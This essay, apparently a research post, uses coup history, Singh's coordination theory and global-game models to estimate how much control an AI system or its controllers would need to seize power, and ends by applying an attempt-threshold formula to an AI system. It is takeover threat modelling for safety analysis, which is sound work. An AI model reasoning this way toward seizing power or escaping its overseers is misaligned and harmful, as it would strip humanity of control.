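# How much control an AI system would need to seize power: what coups show

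## What a decisive advantage is, and why coups bear on it

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that whoever holds it could dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term, and people who write about artificial intelligence use it for what a very capable AI system, or a group in command of one, might some day gain. Nobody has yet dominated the world this way, so there are no cases to study. Coups are a similar event on a smaller scale, in which a few people take control of an organisation far larger than themselves, and several hundred are on record. A coup is an illegal, overt attempt by soldiers or other elites within a state to unseat its sitting executive.

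Coup plotters who command a small part of an army can take control of a whole state within a day. In October 2025, one elite military unit ousted President Andry Rajoelina of Madagascar (Intelpoint, *While Sudan records the highest coup attempts in Africa*). Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar observe in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that a few battalions have sometimes been enough, where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Many writers on AI takeover, by contrast, suppose that the winner must first become stronger than everyone else combined.

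Coups show only part of what an AI system would need to seize power over the world. In a coup, the new rulers take charge of one existing state, whose tax offices and police still work and whose people are used to obeying the government. No government rules the whole world, so a group that took over in Washington or Beijing would still face every other government, several of which have nuclear weapons.

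### How much advantage is decisive?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for complete world domination. This definition doesn't specify how much advantage is needed, which also depends on the holder's surroundings. The EA Forum's glossary entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that purpose today. The entry also suggests that dominating the world may require much more than destroying it, because a dominant power may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. An AI system that destroyed civilisation and was destroyed along with it would have caused a catastrophe without ever holding a decisive advantage.

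Bostrom calls the outcome he had in mind a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and could effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten would all qualify. It is hard to infer from this definition how much power is required, since on Bostrom's account a singleton might run much of human life, or it might only enforce a few background conditions and people would barely notice it.

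In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale tries to make the idea easier to test. An advantage counts as decisive if its holder has the unilateral ability, and the plausible political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while its own development continues. pimpale expects AI to improve over months and years rather than overnight, so that several projects advance side by side and none gets decades ahead. Even then, an actor that could halt its rivals' progress while continuing its own would come to dominate. This is a lower bar than governing the world, and it need not involve fighting. For example, an enforceable treaty that set up one joint AI project, with harsh punishments for countries that broke away, would give the project's leaders a decisive advantage. pimpale doesn't specify how much power it takes to stop rivals. Sabotaging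 a rival's data centres and disarming a nuclear power would both qualify, though the second is far harder.

Including willingness in the definition departs from Bostrom, who separated having an advantage from being willing to use it. pimpale gives the example of a bioweapon that would kill 99 percent of humanity and spare an immune few. A terrorist group might find that acceptable and a democratic government would not, so the weapon is decisive only for the terrorist group. The point is fair, but including willingness makes a decisive advantage harder to measure, because whether an arsenal is decisive then depends on who owns it. Bostrom's usage is clearer for measuring how much control is enough, and willingness belongs with the separate question of who would try to seize power.

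In 2014 the researcher Katja Grace ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book. In the session titled *Superintelligence 7* (2014), participants debated an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, noted that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output (ten trillion dollars). A 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant, Diego Caleiro, thought the requirement too strong, since a project could aim at a small, well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armed forces. Christiano replied that wealth does not turn into force so easily, and that he thought it much likelier that someone would confiscate a dominant firm's assets than that the firm would start seizing other people's.

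Coups show why both of them had a point. Share of output is a poor measure of the power to take control, because armies are a small part of any economy and can still decide who governs. But a firm doesn't gain an army just by growing rich.

The group's historical examples raised a related question about whose strength to count. One participant cited Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered empires of millions with a few hundred men each. Others objected that much of their success was due to disease and that local rebels joined the Spanish in large numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, replied that an AI system would have local allies too, and might win a war that looked from outside like one between human factions. If that is right, the size of the conquering party matters little compared with how many others it can recruit.

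The American nuclear monopoly of the late 1940s suggests the opposite. One participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by using its first bombs without restraint. Another doubted it because the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Grace found the scenario plausible but added that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group inside it would have struggled to do the same. Coups are relevant because such a group would first have had to take control of the American government.

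### What counts as a coup

The most widely used definition of a coup comes from *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011), which compared 14 earlier studies and settled on "illegal and overt attempts" by soldiers or other members of the state's own elite to remove the country's chief executive. This excludes mutinies, such as the Nepalese police revolt against their officers over food rations, which never challenged the prime minister. It also excludes legal pressure, as when a Thai general bluntly advised his prime minister to step down in 2008. Plots and rumours do not count either, partly because governments invent them to justify repression. A coup need not be violent, and most are bloodless.

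The perpetrators of a coup must come from inside the state, which distinguishes coups from civil wars, revolutions and invasions. Civil wars involve large sections of the population, often with no ties to the government, and revolutions are mass uprisings. When a foreign army topples a ruler, as Tanzania's did to Idi Amin in 1979, that is an invasion. A coup can still have foreign help. Powell and Thyne include the Iranian coup of 1953, which the CIA backed, because Iranians carried it out.

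In a self-coup, a leader who lawfully holds office seizes unlawful powers. Powell and Thyne do not count self-coups, because nobody unseats the executive. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) lists 147 of them between 1950 and 2022, and distinguishes them from cases in which an incumbent accumulates power gradually. Leaving out self-coups matters for AI because a head of government with exclusive access to powerful systems would not need to remove anyone from the top office.

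### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne found 457 coup attempts in 94 states between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7 percent) succeeded. A later release of their dataset, which runs through 2023, has 491 attempts and 245 successes, about the same rate. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations still put the total at "more than 490" in *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026). Powell and Thyne then added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, and they have announced substantial revisions to the data.

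Other researchers count differently and get similar results. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. The success rate is 54 percent if conspiracies are left out and 41 percent if they count as failures. Timoneda, writing on failed coups, cites a third dataset, Colpus, in which about half of all attempts since 1946 failed.

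That half is the success rate among people who went ahead, and plotters who expect to lose mostly don't try. It is therefore weak evidence about the chances of a battalion picked at random, and weaker still about those of an AI system. The cases are also concentrated in certain kinds of state. According to Timoneda, nearly three-quarters of attempts took place in dictatorships. Only 12 of the 457 attempts in Powell and Thyne's original data were in Europe, and four of those 12 succeeded. *AI-enabled coups* claims that such a seizure could happen even in an established democracy. That may well be correct, but the historical record for such countries is thin, so the claim has to rest on an argument about what AI changes.

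### People using AI, and AI acting for itself

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a person or small group using AI systems, whereas in an AI takeover the systems seize power for their own ends. *AI-enabled coups* names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage such a coup. Including leaders of AI projects stretches the political scientists' definition, under which the head of a private company is an outsider and cannot stage a coup. The broader definition seems reasonable, because if a company's systems already do the work of ministries and regiments, a person who secretly directs them has a position inside the state, even without an official post.

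Davidson and his co-authors regard AI-enabled human coups and AI takeovers as closely analogous, with overlapping routes to power and safeguards. The two can also be hard to tell apart. Participants in the discussion under their post considered a human leader who believes he is in charge after a coup, while the AI systems that put him there keep him on only because he is useful in international politics. They did not agree on what to call that. One reply argued that a human coup would make an AI takeover very easy, because the leader must trust his AI systems to seize power and cannot ask people to supervise them when most people oppose what he is doing.

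AI takeover is also narrower than "loss of control", a phrase now common in legislation. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the existing definitions and found no agreement. They proposed grading such events by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. Many events on their scale involve no attempt to seize power, such as an AI system disrupting critical infrastructure through a malfunction.

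### Trying, winning and keeping

"How much control would be enough?" runs together three questions that coups let us separate.

The attempt threshold is the amount of control at which trying to seize power becomes worthwhile. A tenant considering a rent strike weighs the rent she might save against the risk of eviction. She may start with two neighbours if she has little to lose, but wait for twenty if she has a lot to lose. The threshold therefore depends on the actor as much as on the odds. A participant in Grace's reading group remarked that the United States would probably have refused an even chance of world hegemony or destruction, whereas an AI system without that aversion to risk, and with far more to gain, might have accepted.

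The success threshold is the amount of control that is enough to win. A child who wants the playground to switch games needs only enough players at the outset that the others start joining them, which can be less than a majority. Mamadou Dia fell short of the threshold when he attempted a coup in Senegal in 1962. He was prime minister, but he could not gain support throughout the military. In the political scientist Naunihal Singh's theory, a small force sometimes gets that support because coup-makers win by convincing others that they are going to win.

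The success threshold can be higher than the attempt threshold, as it was for all 230 failures in the original dataset. It can also be lower, since some officers presumably had the means to take power but never found out because the consequences of a failed attempt were too severe for them to try.

The holding threshold is the amount of control needed to keep power after seizing it. The leaders of the Soviet coup of August 1991 deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days. Powell and Thyne count this as a failure because they require a successful coup to hold power for at least seven days, a cut-off they admit is somewhat arbitrary. A junta that collapsed on the eighth day would count as a success. The familiar fifty percent success rate therefore measures how often plotters seize power and keep it for a week. A singleton would have to hold on against every challenger for as long as it lasted,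 which Bostrom thought might be forever with good enough surveillance and other security technology.

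## How coup-makers win by changing what others expect

In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh asks how a small force can take over a state and compares three accounts of what decides a coup. A coup might work like a battle, an election, or a coordination game, in which each person's best choice is to do what the others do. How much control a plotter needs at the start depends on which account is right.

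### Battles, elections and coordination games

Singh argues that the two sides in a coup are reluctant to use heavy force because they belong to the same country and want to rule it intact. When one side starts to lose, it usually surrenders or flees. Singh is objecting to the view that a coup is a battle, won by the side with more force and better tactics, in which a plotter needs enough loyal units to defeat whatever the government can send. In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, a review of Singh's book, Orbach (2017) traces the battle view to the strategist Edward Luttwak, who stressed secrecy, speed and good intelligence. Luttwak may be closer to Singh than this contrast suggests. In the revised edition of his handbook, *Coup d'État*, Luttwak (2016) describes a coup as a form of politics that requires guns "as an aid to persuasion", and he observes that coups rarely succeed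 if the guns see much use.

If a coup works like an election, the side with the most support wins, and a plotter needs a cause that many officers share. A historian of Nazi Germany once told Orbach that the July 1944 attempt on Hitler's life was a ballot among the generals, and that almost all of them voted for Hitler. Singh rejects this account too. Most of the officers he interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. He also points to Hugo Chávez's failed coup in Venezuela. According to Rabinowitz's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* in The Strategy Bridge, Chávez had widespread support, but Singh thinks he lost because his side's message was garbled.

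If a coup is a coordination game, the winner is the side that most officers expect most other officers to support. Singh uses a textbook game called the battle of the sexes, in which a couple prefer different outings but each would rather go along with the other's choice than go out alone. Officers may likewise disagree about who should govern, but most would rather end up on the same side than shoot at each other. Once they all expect one side to win, whether the government or the plotters, backing that side is the safe choice, so even a weak or unpopular side can win.

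On this account, plotters need enough force and standing to make their victory believable. That might take one regiment in a country with frequent coups and most of the general staff in a country that has never had a coup, so the threshold for success isn't a fixed number of soldiers.

### How a claim of victory becomes true

When a coup begins, a commander has to choose a side before he knows who will win. If he chooses wrongly, he may lose his career or his life. Many officers also fear starting a civil war. Singh told Democracy Paradox (*Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion*, 2022) that the Spanish Civil War grew out of a coup that neither succeeded nor collapsed, and that the memory haunts soldiers. Some officers say they backed the side that was starting to win, although they preferred the other, because they did not want bloodshed over their own politics.

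Both dangers depend on what everyone else does, so each commander watches the others. A colonel who is willing to defend the president has little reason to do so if he expects to be alone. He looks for clues in the plotters' rank, which units have moved, and how the last coup ended. If it succeeded, he may think this one will too, and that his colleagues think the same.

The plotters take advantage of this by announcing that they have already won. Singh described this step in an interview about Juan Guaidó's 2019 uprising attempt in Venezuela, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups*. A skilled coup-maker claims to have the support of everybody in the military, so that any resistance looks minor and futile. Even if the claim is false at first, it becomes true when enough officers believe it and either join the coup or stay in their barracks. Singh calls this "making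 a fact".

Plotters therefore waste their airtime if they use it to explain why their cause is just, because undecided officers need to know who else has joined. A general who shows his face is also more convincing than an anonymous statement. Singh told the radio programme On the Media that viewers assume a general would take such a risk only if he expected to succeed. News reports can help the plotters by accident. A coup is usually a struggle between factions of the military, so a reporter who announces that "the military" has taken over repeats one faction's claim.

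For the announcement to work, officers must hear it and know that the others have heard it too. Imagine ten colonels, each willing to join if the other nine will. If the plotters phone each colonel privately and say that the whole army is on board, he doesn't know whether the other nine got the same call, so he has a reason to wait. If the plotters say it on national radio instead, the announcement becomes common knowledge, meaning that every colonel knows the others heard it, knows that they know he heard it, and so on. This gives the colonels something they can all act on at once, though it doesn't force anyone to join, since all ten might find the announcement ridiculous.

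Singh thinks social media is bad at creating common knowledge. A Venezuelan commander who saw Guaidó's message on Twitter couldn't tell how many other officers had seen it, and he would have guessed very few, because military intelligence could treat a soldier who followed Guaidó's account as a traitor. Even viral posts spread more slowly than a broadcast, which matters because coups take only hours. The soldiers standing behind Guaidó in his video were also low-ranking, so viewers learned little about what the army's commanders would do. Singh doesn't think the problem is permanent. He told On the Media in 2016 that social media could do the job of a broadcaster to the extent that it reaches a very large number of people quickly and creates common knowledge.

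### Why generals do better than colonels

Singh collected every coup attempt he could find between 1950 and 2000, 471 in all, of which 238 succeeded. He counted a coup as successful if its makers held power for at least a week, the same minimum that Powell and Thyne use, and the new government was substantively different (quoted in Anderson 2016, *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*).

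A list of coups doesn't record what officers believed, so Singh looked for indirect evidence. He found it in how success correlates with the plotters' rank and with the outcomes of earlier coups. He sorts attempts into coups from the top, usually by generals; coups from the middle, by majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels; and coups from the bottom, by enlisted men and officers up to captain. Plotters of higher rank are more likely to succeed.

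*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) examined 477 military coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. Elite officers succeeded in 76.4 percent of their attempts, and all other officers in 29 percent. The paper defines elite officers as political insiders, such as defence ministers, service chiefs and members of a ruling junta, so the term doesn't quite mean officers of high rank. It classes the Egyptian coup of 1952 as an outsiders' coup, although a general took part, because Colonel Nasser led it. It counts Nasser's second coup, in 1954, as an elite coup because he was by then a member of the junta.

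This result makes sense because a general knows the other commanders, has influence over them, and controls much of the information that reaches them. When he says that the army is behind him, they have reason to believe it. Singh calls this soft power. Majors and colonels are in charge of the units that do the fighting, while a general depends on others to carry out his orders. That would matter more if coups were battles, but generals may not even need to put soldiers on the streets. The political scientist Erica De Bruin, quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, writes that plotters who can coordinate extensively beforehand "simply announce that they have taken power".

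Colonels and majors have troops but less influence over their peers, so they depend more on a public announcement. Junior officers and enlisted men have the fewest troops and the least influence, and their coups are more likely to turn bloody. Singh treats violence as a sign of weakness because plotters use force to make up for a lack of support.

Sutton (2016), in a review also titled *Seizing Power*, suggests another explanation for the pattern, which is that higher rank may simply bring more hard power. A general's orders can move thousands of men, some of whom may not know they are taking part in a coup. Singh could reply that soldiers obey a rebel general partly because they expect other soldiers to obey him. That is plausible, but a correlation between rank and success cannot separate the effect of obedience from the effect of expectations.

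The gap may also reflect who chooses to attempt a coup, and when. *When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) models plotters who act as soon as their chances justify the risk of hanging. Their success rate is then a measure of the odds they required before acting, and only weak evidence about the government they attacked. A comfortable general might wait for a three-in-four chance, while a desperate captain might accept one in four. Generals would then win more often even if rank gave them no advantage once a coup was under way. Capozza also treats coups as a coordination problem, so his argument is compatible with Singh's mechanism, but it weakens the evidence from rank.

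Singh's other statistical evidence, the link with earlier coups, is also open to doubt. Rabinowitz points out that officers who respect a new plotter may blame past failures on the incompetence of the people who led them.

### What officers in Ghana told Singh

The interviews are more direct evidence of what people expected. Singh spent 300 hours interviewing people who had taken part in coups, often for about six hours each, and then interviewed others who knew them. He used these conversations to reconstruct seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981. He classes two as coups from the top (1975 and 1978), two from the middle (1967 and 1972), and three from the bottom (May 1979, June 1979 and 1981).

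The officers described the calculation the theory requires. They said they had to choose the side more likely to win, out of self-interest and responsibility for their men. Commanders were unwilling to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause or lead them into a firefight against their own army. This would explain why coups kill far fewer people than the weapons on both sides could.

Singh gives a reason to be cautious about such testimony. Some plotters persuaded him that they had acted because an elected leader was becoming less democratic, but he then discovered that they had started plotting years earlier, when the situation was very different. Even after many hours of interviews, he did not feel able to judge people's motives. The same doubt applies to an officer who says he changed sides to prevent bloodshed, because that sounds better than saying he was afraid or wanted a promotion.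 Officers' actions, and the order in which they took them, are firmer evidence than the reasons they gave later.

In the 1967 attempt, the conspirators gained control of the messaging and created what Singh calls a "fog of coup", in which senior officers hesitated to oppose them. Singh believes they came close to winning. Rabinowitz finds it an odd example for his theory, because the coup failed when loyal mid-level officers confronted and arrested the plotters. She thinks this shows that loyalty was stronger than messaging. Both readings may be partly right. The broadcast seems to have paralysed the people who were waiting to see what others would do, but it did not stop a few officers who were prepared to act without waiting.

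Rabinowitz also questions the choice of 1975 as a case. That year Ghana's military ruler, Acheampong, removed mid-level officers and concentrated power in his own hands, which most scholars would call a purge. Because he already ruled, he did not have to persuade anyone that he was about to take power, so the case adds little support for the theory.

### Spain in 1981 and the Soviet Union in 1991

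On 23 February 1981, a lieutenant colonel of Spain's Civil Guard stormed the parliament with about 200 men and took its members hostage, while a general in Valencia sent tanks into the streets. The plotters told other commanders that King Juan Carlos was on their side. That night the king appeared on television in his military uniform and opposed the coup. Singh thinks this broadcast defeated the coup.

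After the king's speech, the plotters had as many soldiers as before, but they could no longer convince commanders that the rest of the army would join the coup. Every commander now knew that the king opposed it and that every other commander had heard him say so, which meant that joining was no longer the safe choice.

However, the broadcast was probably not the only reason officers stood down. The king had spent the evening telephoning regional commanders, so he had already persuaded some of them privately before he went on air. He was also the commander-in-chief, so the officers may have been following an order, regardless of what they expected their colleagues to do.

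The Soviet coup of August 1991 is harder to explain as a battle, because the stronger side lost. The committee that deposed Gorbachev included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, and the military's leadership supported it. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, opposed the committee, and his supporters had much less force.

According to Orbach's summary of Singh's chapter, Yeltsin's side won through a misinformation campaign. It convinced the public, the army and the politicians that the committee was a group of decrepit old men without support, and that officers and soldiers were leaving it in great numbers. The plotters lost confidence too, and were almost certain that their troops would not obey. They called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards. Here it was the defenders who made a fact,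 by saying that the army was deserting the plotters before most of it had and leading the plotters to act as if this were true.

This is good evidence that superior force is not enough to win a coup. It is less clear that the soldiers held back because of what they expected other units to do. Crowds had gathered around the parliament, and some troops may have been unwilling to fire on them regardless of what anyone else did. If so, civilians mattered more than Singh allows, since he holds that they have little effect on a coup unless they can influence officers.

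### Does the message cause the victory?

A believable broadcast may result from strength rather than create it. Rabinowitz argues that plotters may get to broadcast, and find a receptive audience, because the army or the public already regards the government as illegitimate. Opponents of a popular regime may fail to make a convincing case simply because they don't have one. The Soviet case partly answers this objection, because the side with more force failed to control what people believed. But one case can't show how often the stronger side is not the more credible one.

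Plotters can also take over a broadcaster and still lose. In Turkey in July 2016, soldiers seized the state broadcaster and had a statement read out, and later entered the studios of CNN Türk. President Erdoğan, whom they had failed to capture or kill, spoke to the country on television through a phone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the major opposition parties denounced the coup. Singh thinks the plotters handled the announcement badly. They had a newscaster read it, no coup leader appeared or gave his name, and they left CNN Türk on air long enough for Erdoğan to use it.

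Singh's criticisms are sensible, but he made them after the coup had failed. If every failed broadcast counts as a bad one, no failure could be evidence against the theory. A fairer test would have people rate announcements for credibility without knowing how the coups ended. Comparing similar plotters also helps. *What makes coups outside the chain of command in Turkey succeed* (2020) applies Singh's framework to four Turkish attempts by junior and mid-ranking officers. The 1960 attempt succeeded, but those in 1962, 1963 and 2016 failed. None had the chain of command behind it, so rank alone cannot explain why one succeeded.

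Orbach accepts that coups are coordination games but disputes Singh's view that ideology doesn't matter. In July 1944 the plotters against Hitler told other officers that the entire army had joined them, and for a few hours many were swayed. Then Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler was alive. Both sides assumed that German soldiers would not turn against a living Hitler, so the plotters' claim was no longer credible and even their supporters began to desert them. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of the city centre, and undecided officers seemed to be leaning towards them. The emperor then ordered the army to put the revolt down. Hardly any officer could imagine his colleagues defying a man they considered divine, so the rebels lost support.

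The theory fits both cases if it takes ideology into account. Officers' political beliefs may not decide which side they take, but they limit what officers expect their colleagues to do, and therefore which announcements they will believe. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025) finds that coups succeed more often when the plotters capture the leader, perhaps partly because a leader who is still free to speak can contradict them.

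Expectations also differ from country to country. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and his data begin in 1950, so they leave out earlier coups in Europe, China and Japan. Anderson argues that a country where bloodless coups are routine needs a different analysis from one like Chile, where Pinochet's coup was a complete break with legitimacy. Singh's theory gives a reason to expect this difference. In a country where no coup has succeeded in living memory, officers will assume that the next one will fail and that their colleagues think the same. Plotters would have to overcome that belief before anyone joined them, so they would need much more support at the start.

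Luttwak now doubts that plotters gain much by seizing "the radio station", because even very small countries may have a dozen broadcasters and, he thinks, broadcasting matters less as people turn to social media. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to win by monopolising the news, but less so for Singh's theory, since officers still have to guess what other officers will do, however they get their information. Orbach argues that neither side can expect to silence the other any more, so each has to be more convincing than its rival while both are on air, as Yeltsin was in 1991. That probably favours the government, because plotters need nearly everyone to believe that the matter is settled, and a president with one working channel can show that it is not.

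## Calculating the threshold for trying and for winning

A coordination game usually has more than one stable outcome. The same officers might all join a coup or all stay in their barracks, depending on what they expect each other to do, so counting soldiers is not enough to predict who will win.

In the 1990s economists found that they could get a single prediction out of such games by giving each player a slightly different private estimate of the government's strength, instead of assuming that everyone knows it exactly. Games of this kind are called global games, and economists have used them to study currency crises and bank runs as well as revolts. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) fits one to the record of coups.

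### How the game works

Suppose many officers each decide whether to join a coup without seeing what the others do, and no single officer has much effect on the outcome. The government falls if the share who join, A, is at least θ (theta), which measures the government's strength. If θ is 0.3, for example, the government falls if at least 30 percent of the officers join. If θ is zero or less, it falls even if nobody joins, and if θ is above 1, it survives even if everybody does.

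An officer who joins a coup gains b if it succeeds, perhaps a promotion or a ministry, and loses k if it fails, perhaps his job or his life. If he stays out, he gains and loses nothing either way. If he puts the chance of success at p, joining is worth pb − (1 − p)k to him. This is positive when p is greater than k/(b + k), so an officer with as much to lose as to gain needs a better than even chance, and one with nine times as much to lose as to gain needs a chance above 90 percent.

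His chance of success depends on what his colleagues do, and they are making the same calculation. Suppose that everyone's estimate of θ is nearly exact, but no two estimates are quite the same. Officers whose estimates fall below some cutoff will join, and the rest will stay out. To find the cutoff, consider an officer whose estimate falls exactly on it. He knows θ almost perfectly, but he has no idea whether his estimate is high or low compared with his colleagues'. Perhaps 5 percent of them have a lower estimate, or perhaps 95 percent do, and he has no reason to think one share likelier than another. The officers with lower estimates are the ones who will join, so for him A could equally be anything from 0 to 1. The chance that A is at least θ is therefore 1 − θ. Since he is undecided, this chance must equal k/(b + k), which gives the threshold:

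θ* = b/(b + k)

The coup wins if the government's strength is at or below θ*, and fails if it is above.

| What joiners stand to gain and lose | Chance of success a joiner needs | Strongest government that falls |
|---|---|---|
| Nine times as much to gain (b = 9k) | 10% | 0.9 |
| Equal amounts (b = k) | 50% | 0.5 |
| Nine times as much to lose (k = 9b) | 90% | 0.1 |

When b = k, a government will fall if 40 percent of the officers are enough to topple it and survive if it takes 60 percent, although all the officers acting together could topple it in either case. When k = 9b, a government is safe even if 15 percent are enough. Harsh punishment for failed plotters can therefore protect a government that has very little support.

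Nearly all the officers join or nearly none do, because their estimates are so close together. Suppose b = k, so that the threshold is 0.5, and no estimate is off by more than 0.001. If the government's true strength is 0.49, every officer's estimate is between 0.489 and 0.491, which is below the threshold, so everyone joins. If the true strength is 0.51, every estimate is above the threshold and nobody joins. The officers split only when the true strength is within 0.001 of the threshold.

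The officers can't all expect failure and stay at home, as they could in the ordinary coordination game, because some governments would fall even if nobody joined. An officer who thinks θ is below zero joins whatever he expects the others to do. An officer whose estimate is slightly above zero knows that many colleagues may have estimates below zero and will join, and that very few are needed, so he joins too. The same reasoning applies to an officer with a slightly higher estimate, and so on upwards for as long as 1 − θ is greater than k/(b + k). A similar chain of refusals runs downwards from governments that nobody could topple, and the two chains meet at θ*.

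This argument requires officers' private estimates to be precise relative to the information they all share. If officers rely mostly on public information, the game can again have several outcomes, and expectations alone determine which one occurs. The broadcasts Singh studied can then affect the outcome, because they give all officers the same information at once. Public information may also explain why street protests can set off a coup. In Casper and Tyson's *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* (2014), a protest gives elites a public signal about the leadership. They react to it more strongly than its content warrants because they know that other elites have seen it too.

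### Fitting the game to the record of coups

Baker and colleagues used the Cline Center's data for 1950 to 2021. Of 10,764 country-years (one country in one year), 839 had at least one coup attempt, and an attempt succeeded in 376 of those.

Nobody can observe θ or b directly, so the paper infers them from facts about each country, such as its income and how long its regime has lasted. It sets k to 1, so that b measures the gain relative to the loss. It also assumes that an attempt happens whenever b is above zero, and that the government's strength then affects only whether the attempt wins. This makes the estimates possible, but it means that a strong-looking government never deters plotters in the model.

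Attempts were rarer in countries that were richer, growing faster or more democratic, and in those with longer-lived regimes. In the model, this means that a coup in these countries offered its participants less. The same factors did very little to predict whether an attempt would succeed, which Baker and colleagues attribute to the small number of attempts compared with the number of country-years. One of the few clear results was that governments with more coup-proofing (arrangements meant to stop the army from seizing power) seemed to be weaker. The paper suggests that governments adopt such arrangements because they are in danger, much as people take medicine because they are ill.

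The paper also estimates the errors in officers' private estimates of a government's strength. These errors are large, with a standard deviation of between 1 and 1.75 on a scale where the strength of governments itself has a standard deviation of 1. The formula b/(b + k) assumes errors close to zero. With larger errors, officers rely more on what they already believed about the government, which changes the threshold. Solving the paper's general equation with its simplest set of estimates (an error standard deviation of 1.02 and an average strength of 0.07) gives a threshold of about 0.76 when b = k, instead of 0.5, and about 0.03 when k = 9b, instead of 0.1. Officers with more to lose still protect weaker governments, as in the formula, but the exact numbers shouldn't be taken as measurements of any real army.

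To estimate these errors, Baker and colleagues needed to know how many people took part in each coup, which the data do not record. They assumed that participation was below 10 percent in coups labelled conspiratorial and above 90 percent in coups labelled popular. None of the 198 conspiratorial coups succeeded, while 71 of the 82 popular ones did. This difference may exaggerate the support for a theory in which coups win by attracting joiners, because the labels could partly reflect the outcomes. The Cline Center lists conspiracies separately from both failed and successful attempts, so a plot with that label could hardly have succeeded. People may also publicly support a coup because it is already winning.

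Baker and colleagues then used the model to estimate how history might have differed in the 5,076 country-years for which they had full data. Each row after the first changes one factor by one standard deviation.

| Scenario | Attempts | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 398 | 225 | 173 |
| More democracy, so less to gain from a coup | 370 | 207 | 163 |
| More coup-proofing, which lowers estimated strength | 398 | 198 | 200 |
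| More reliable information | 398 | 225 | 173 |

Reducing what people could gain from a coup cut the number of attempts by 7 percent. Weakening governments raised the number of successes by about 15 percent. It left the number of attempts unchanged because the model doesn't let strength affect attempts. If coup-proofing is a symptom of weakness, the third row doesn't give a government reason to scrap it. Better information barely changed how many coups succeeded, but it made mismatches rarer. The number of popular coups that failed fell from three to about one, which is too few cases to support a firm conclusion.

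### Do people play this way?

Experiments give the theory mixed support. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, found that people use cutoffs, which move in the predicted direction when the payoffs change. But players behaved much the same whether they had private estimates or all saw the true value. In the theory this difference matters a great deal, because private estimates reduce several possible outcomes to one.

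Helland, Iachan and colleagues (2021), in *Information quality and regime change*, put 160 students in Norway into groups of ten. Each student could take a safe 20 units of experimental money or join an attack, which paid Y units if enough students joined and nothing if they didn't. A higher Y raised the payoff and lowered the number of attackers needed (at Y = 50, five of the ten had to attack). Each student saw only a private estimate of Y, which could be off by up to 10 points in some groups and up to 20 in others.

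About 90 percent of the students behaved consistently with a sensible cutoff. With these payoffs, the theory predicts that people with poor information should attack at estimates above 37.8, and people with good information only above 41.4. In the first round, students with good information instead attacked above 37.1 on average, and those with poor information only above 42.8. The evidence for this reversal is modest (16 groups, p = 0.08), though another experiment that Helland and colleagues discuss also found it. Their explanation is that most people reason only a step or two ahead about what others will do, whereas the theory assumes they reason through every step. If officers are like these students, poor information may make them more cautious than the model predicts.

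The most important result for coups comes from Heinemann (2024), *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, which tested players with different payoffs. The global game predicted their choices poorly and even got the direction of some changes wrong. A simpler rule predicted them better. It has each player assume that every possible number of others joining is equally likely, and choose the best response. This rule gives the same answer as the global game when all players are alike, but it gives each officer his own threshold when they differ. An officer with b = k would join against any government with strength below 0.5, while a colleague with k = 9b would join only if it were below 0.1, so the army could split.

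Students playing for small sums face very different stakes from officers who might be shot. Still, the experiments suggest that b/(b + k) is a rough guide to how one person decides, and that predictions for a whole army are less reliable.

### When is it worth trying?

So far an attempt has simply happened, and the question has been who joins it. Whoever starts the coup faces a different choice, because if he does nothing there may be no coup to join. Let S be the value to him of succeeding, F the value of failing and W the value of waiting. If his chance of success is p, trying is worth pS + (1 − p)F. This is better than waiting when

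p > (W − F)/(S − F)

Suppose a colonel rates ruling the country at 100, being shot at 0, and his present career at 60. If plotters who fail are shot, he should attempt a coup only if his chance of success is above 60 percent. If he then learns that the president plans to dismiss him and put him on trial, waiting may be worth only 20, and a chance above 20 percent is enough. If instead his career is safe but failed plotters are exiled, and he rates exile at 40, he needs a chance above (60 − 40)/(100 − 40), or one in three. Both changes lower the chance of success he needs to justify trying, but neither adds to his forces. The same arithmetic would apply to an AI system with preferences over these outcomes, although it could value them very differently from a colonel.

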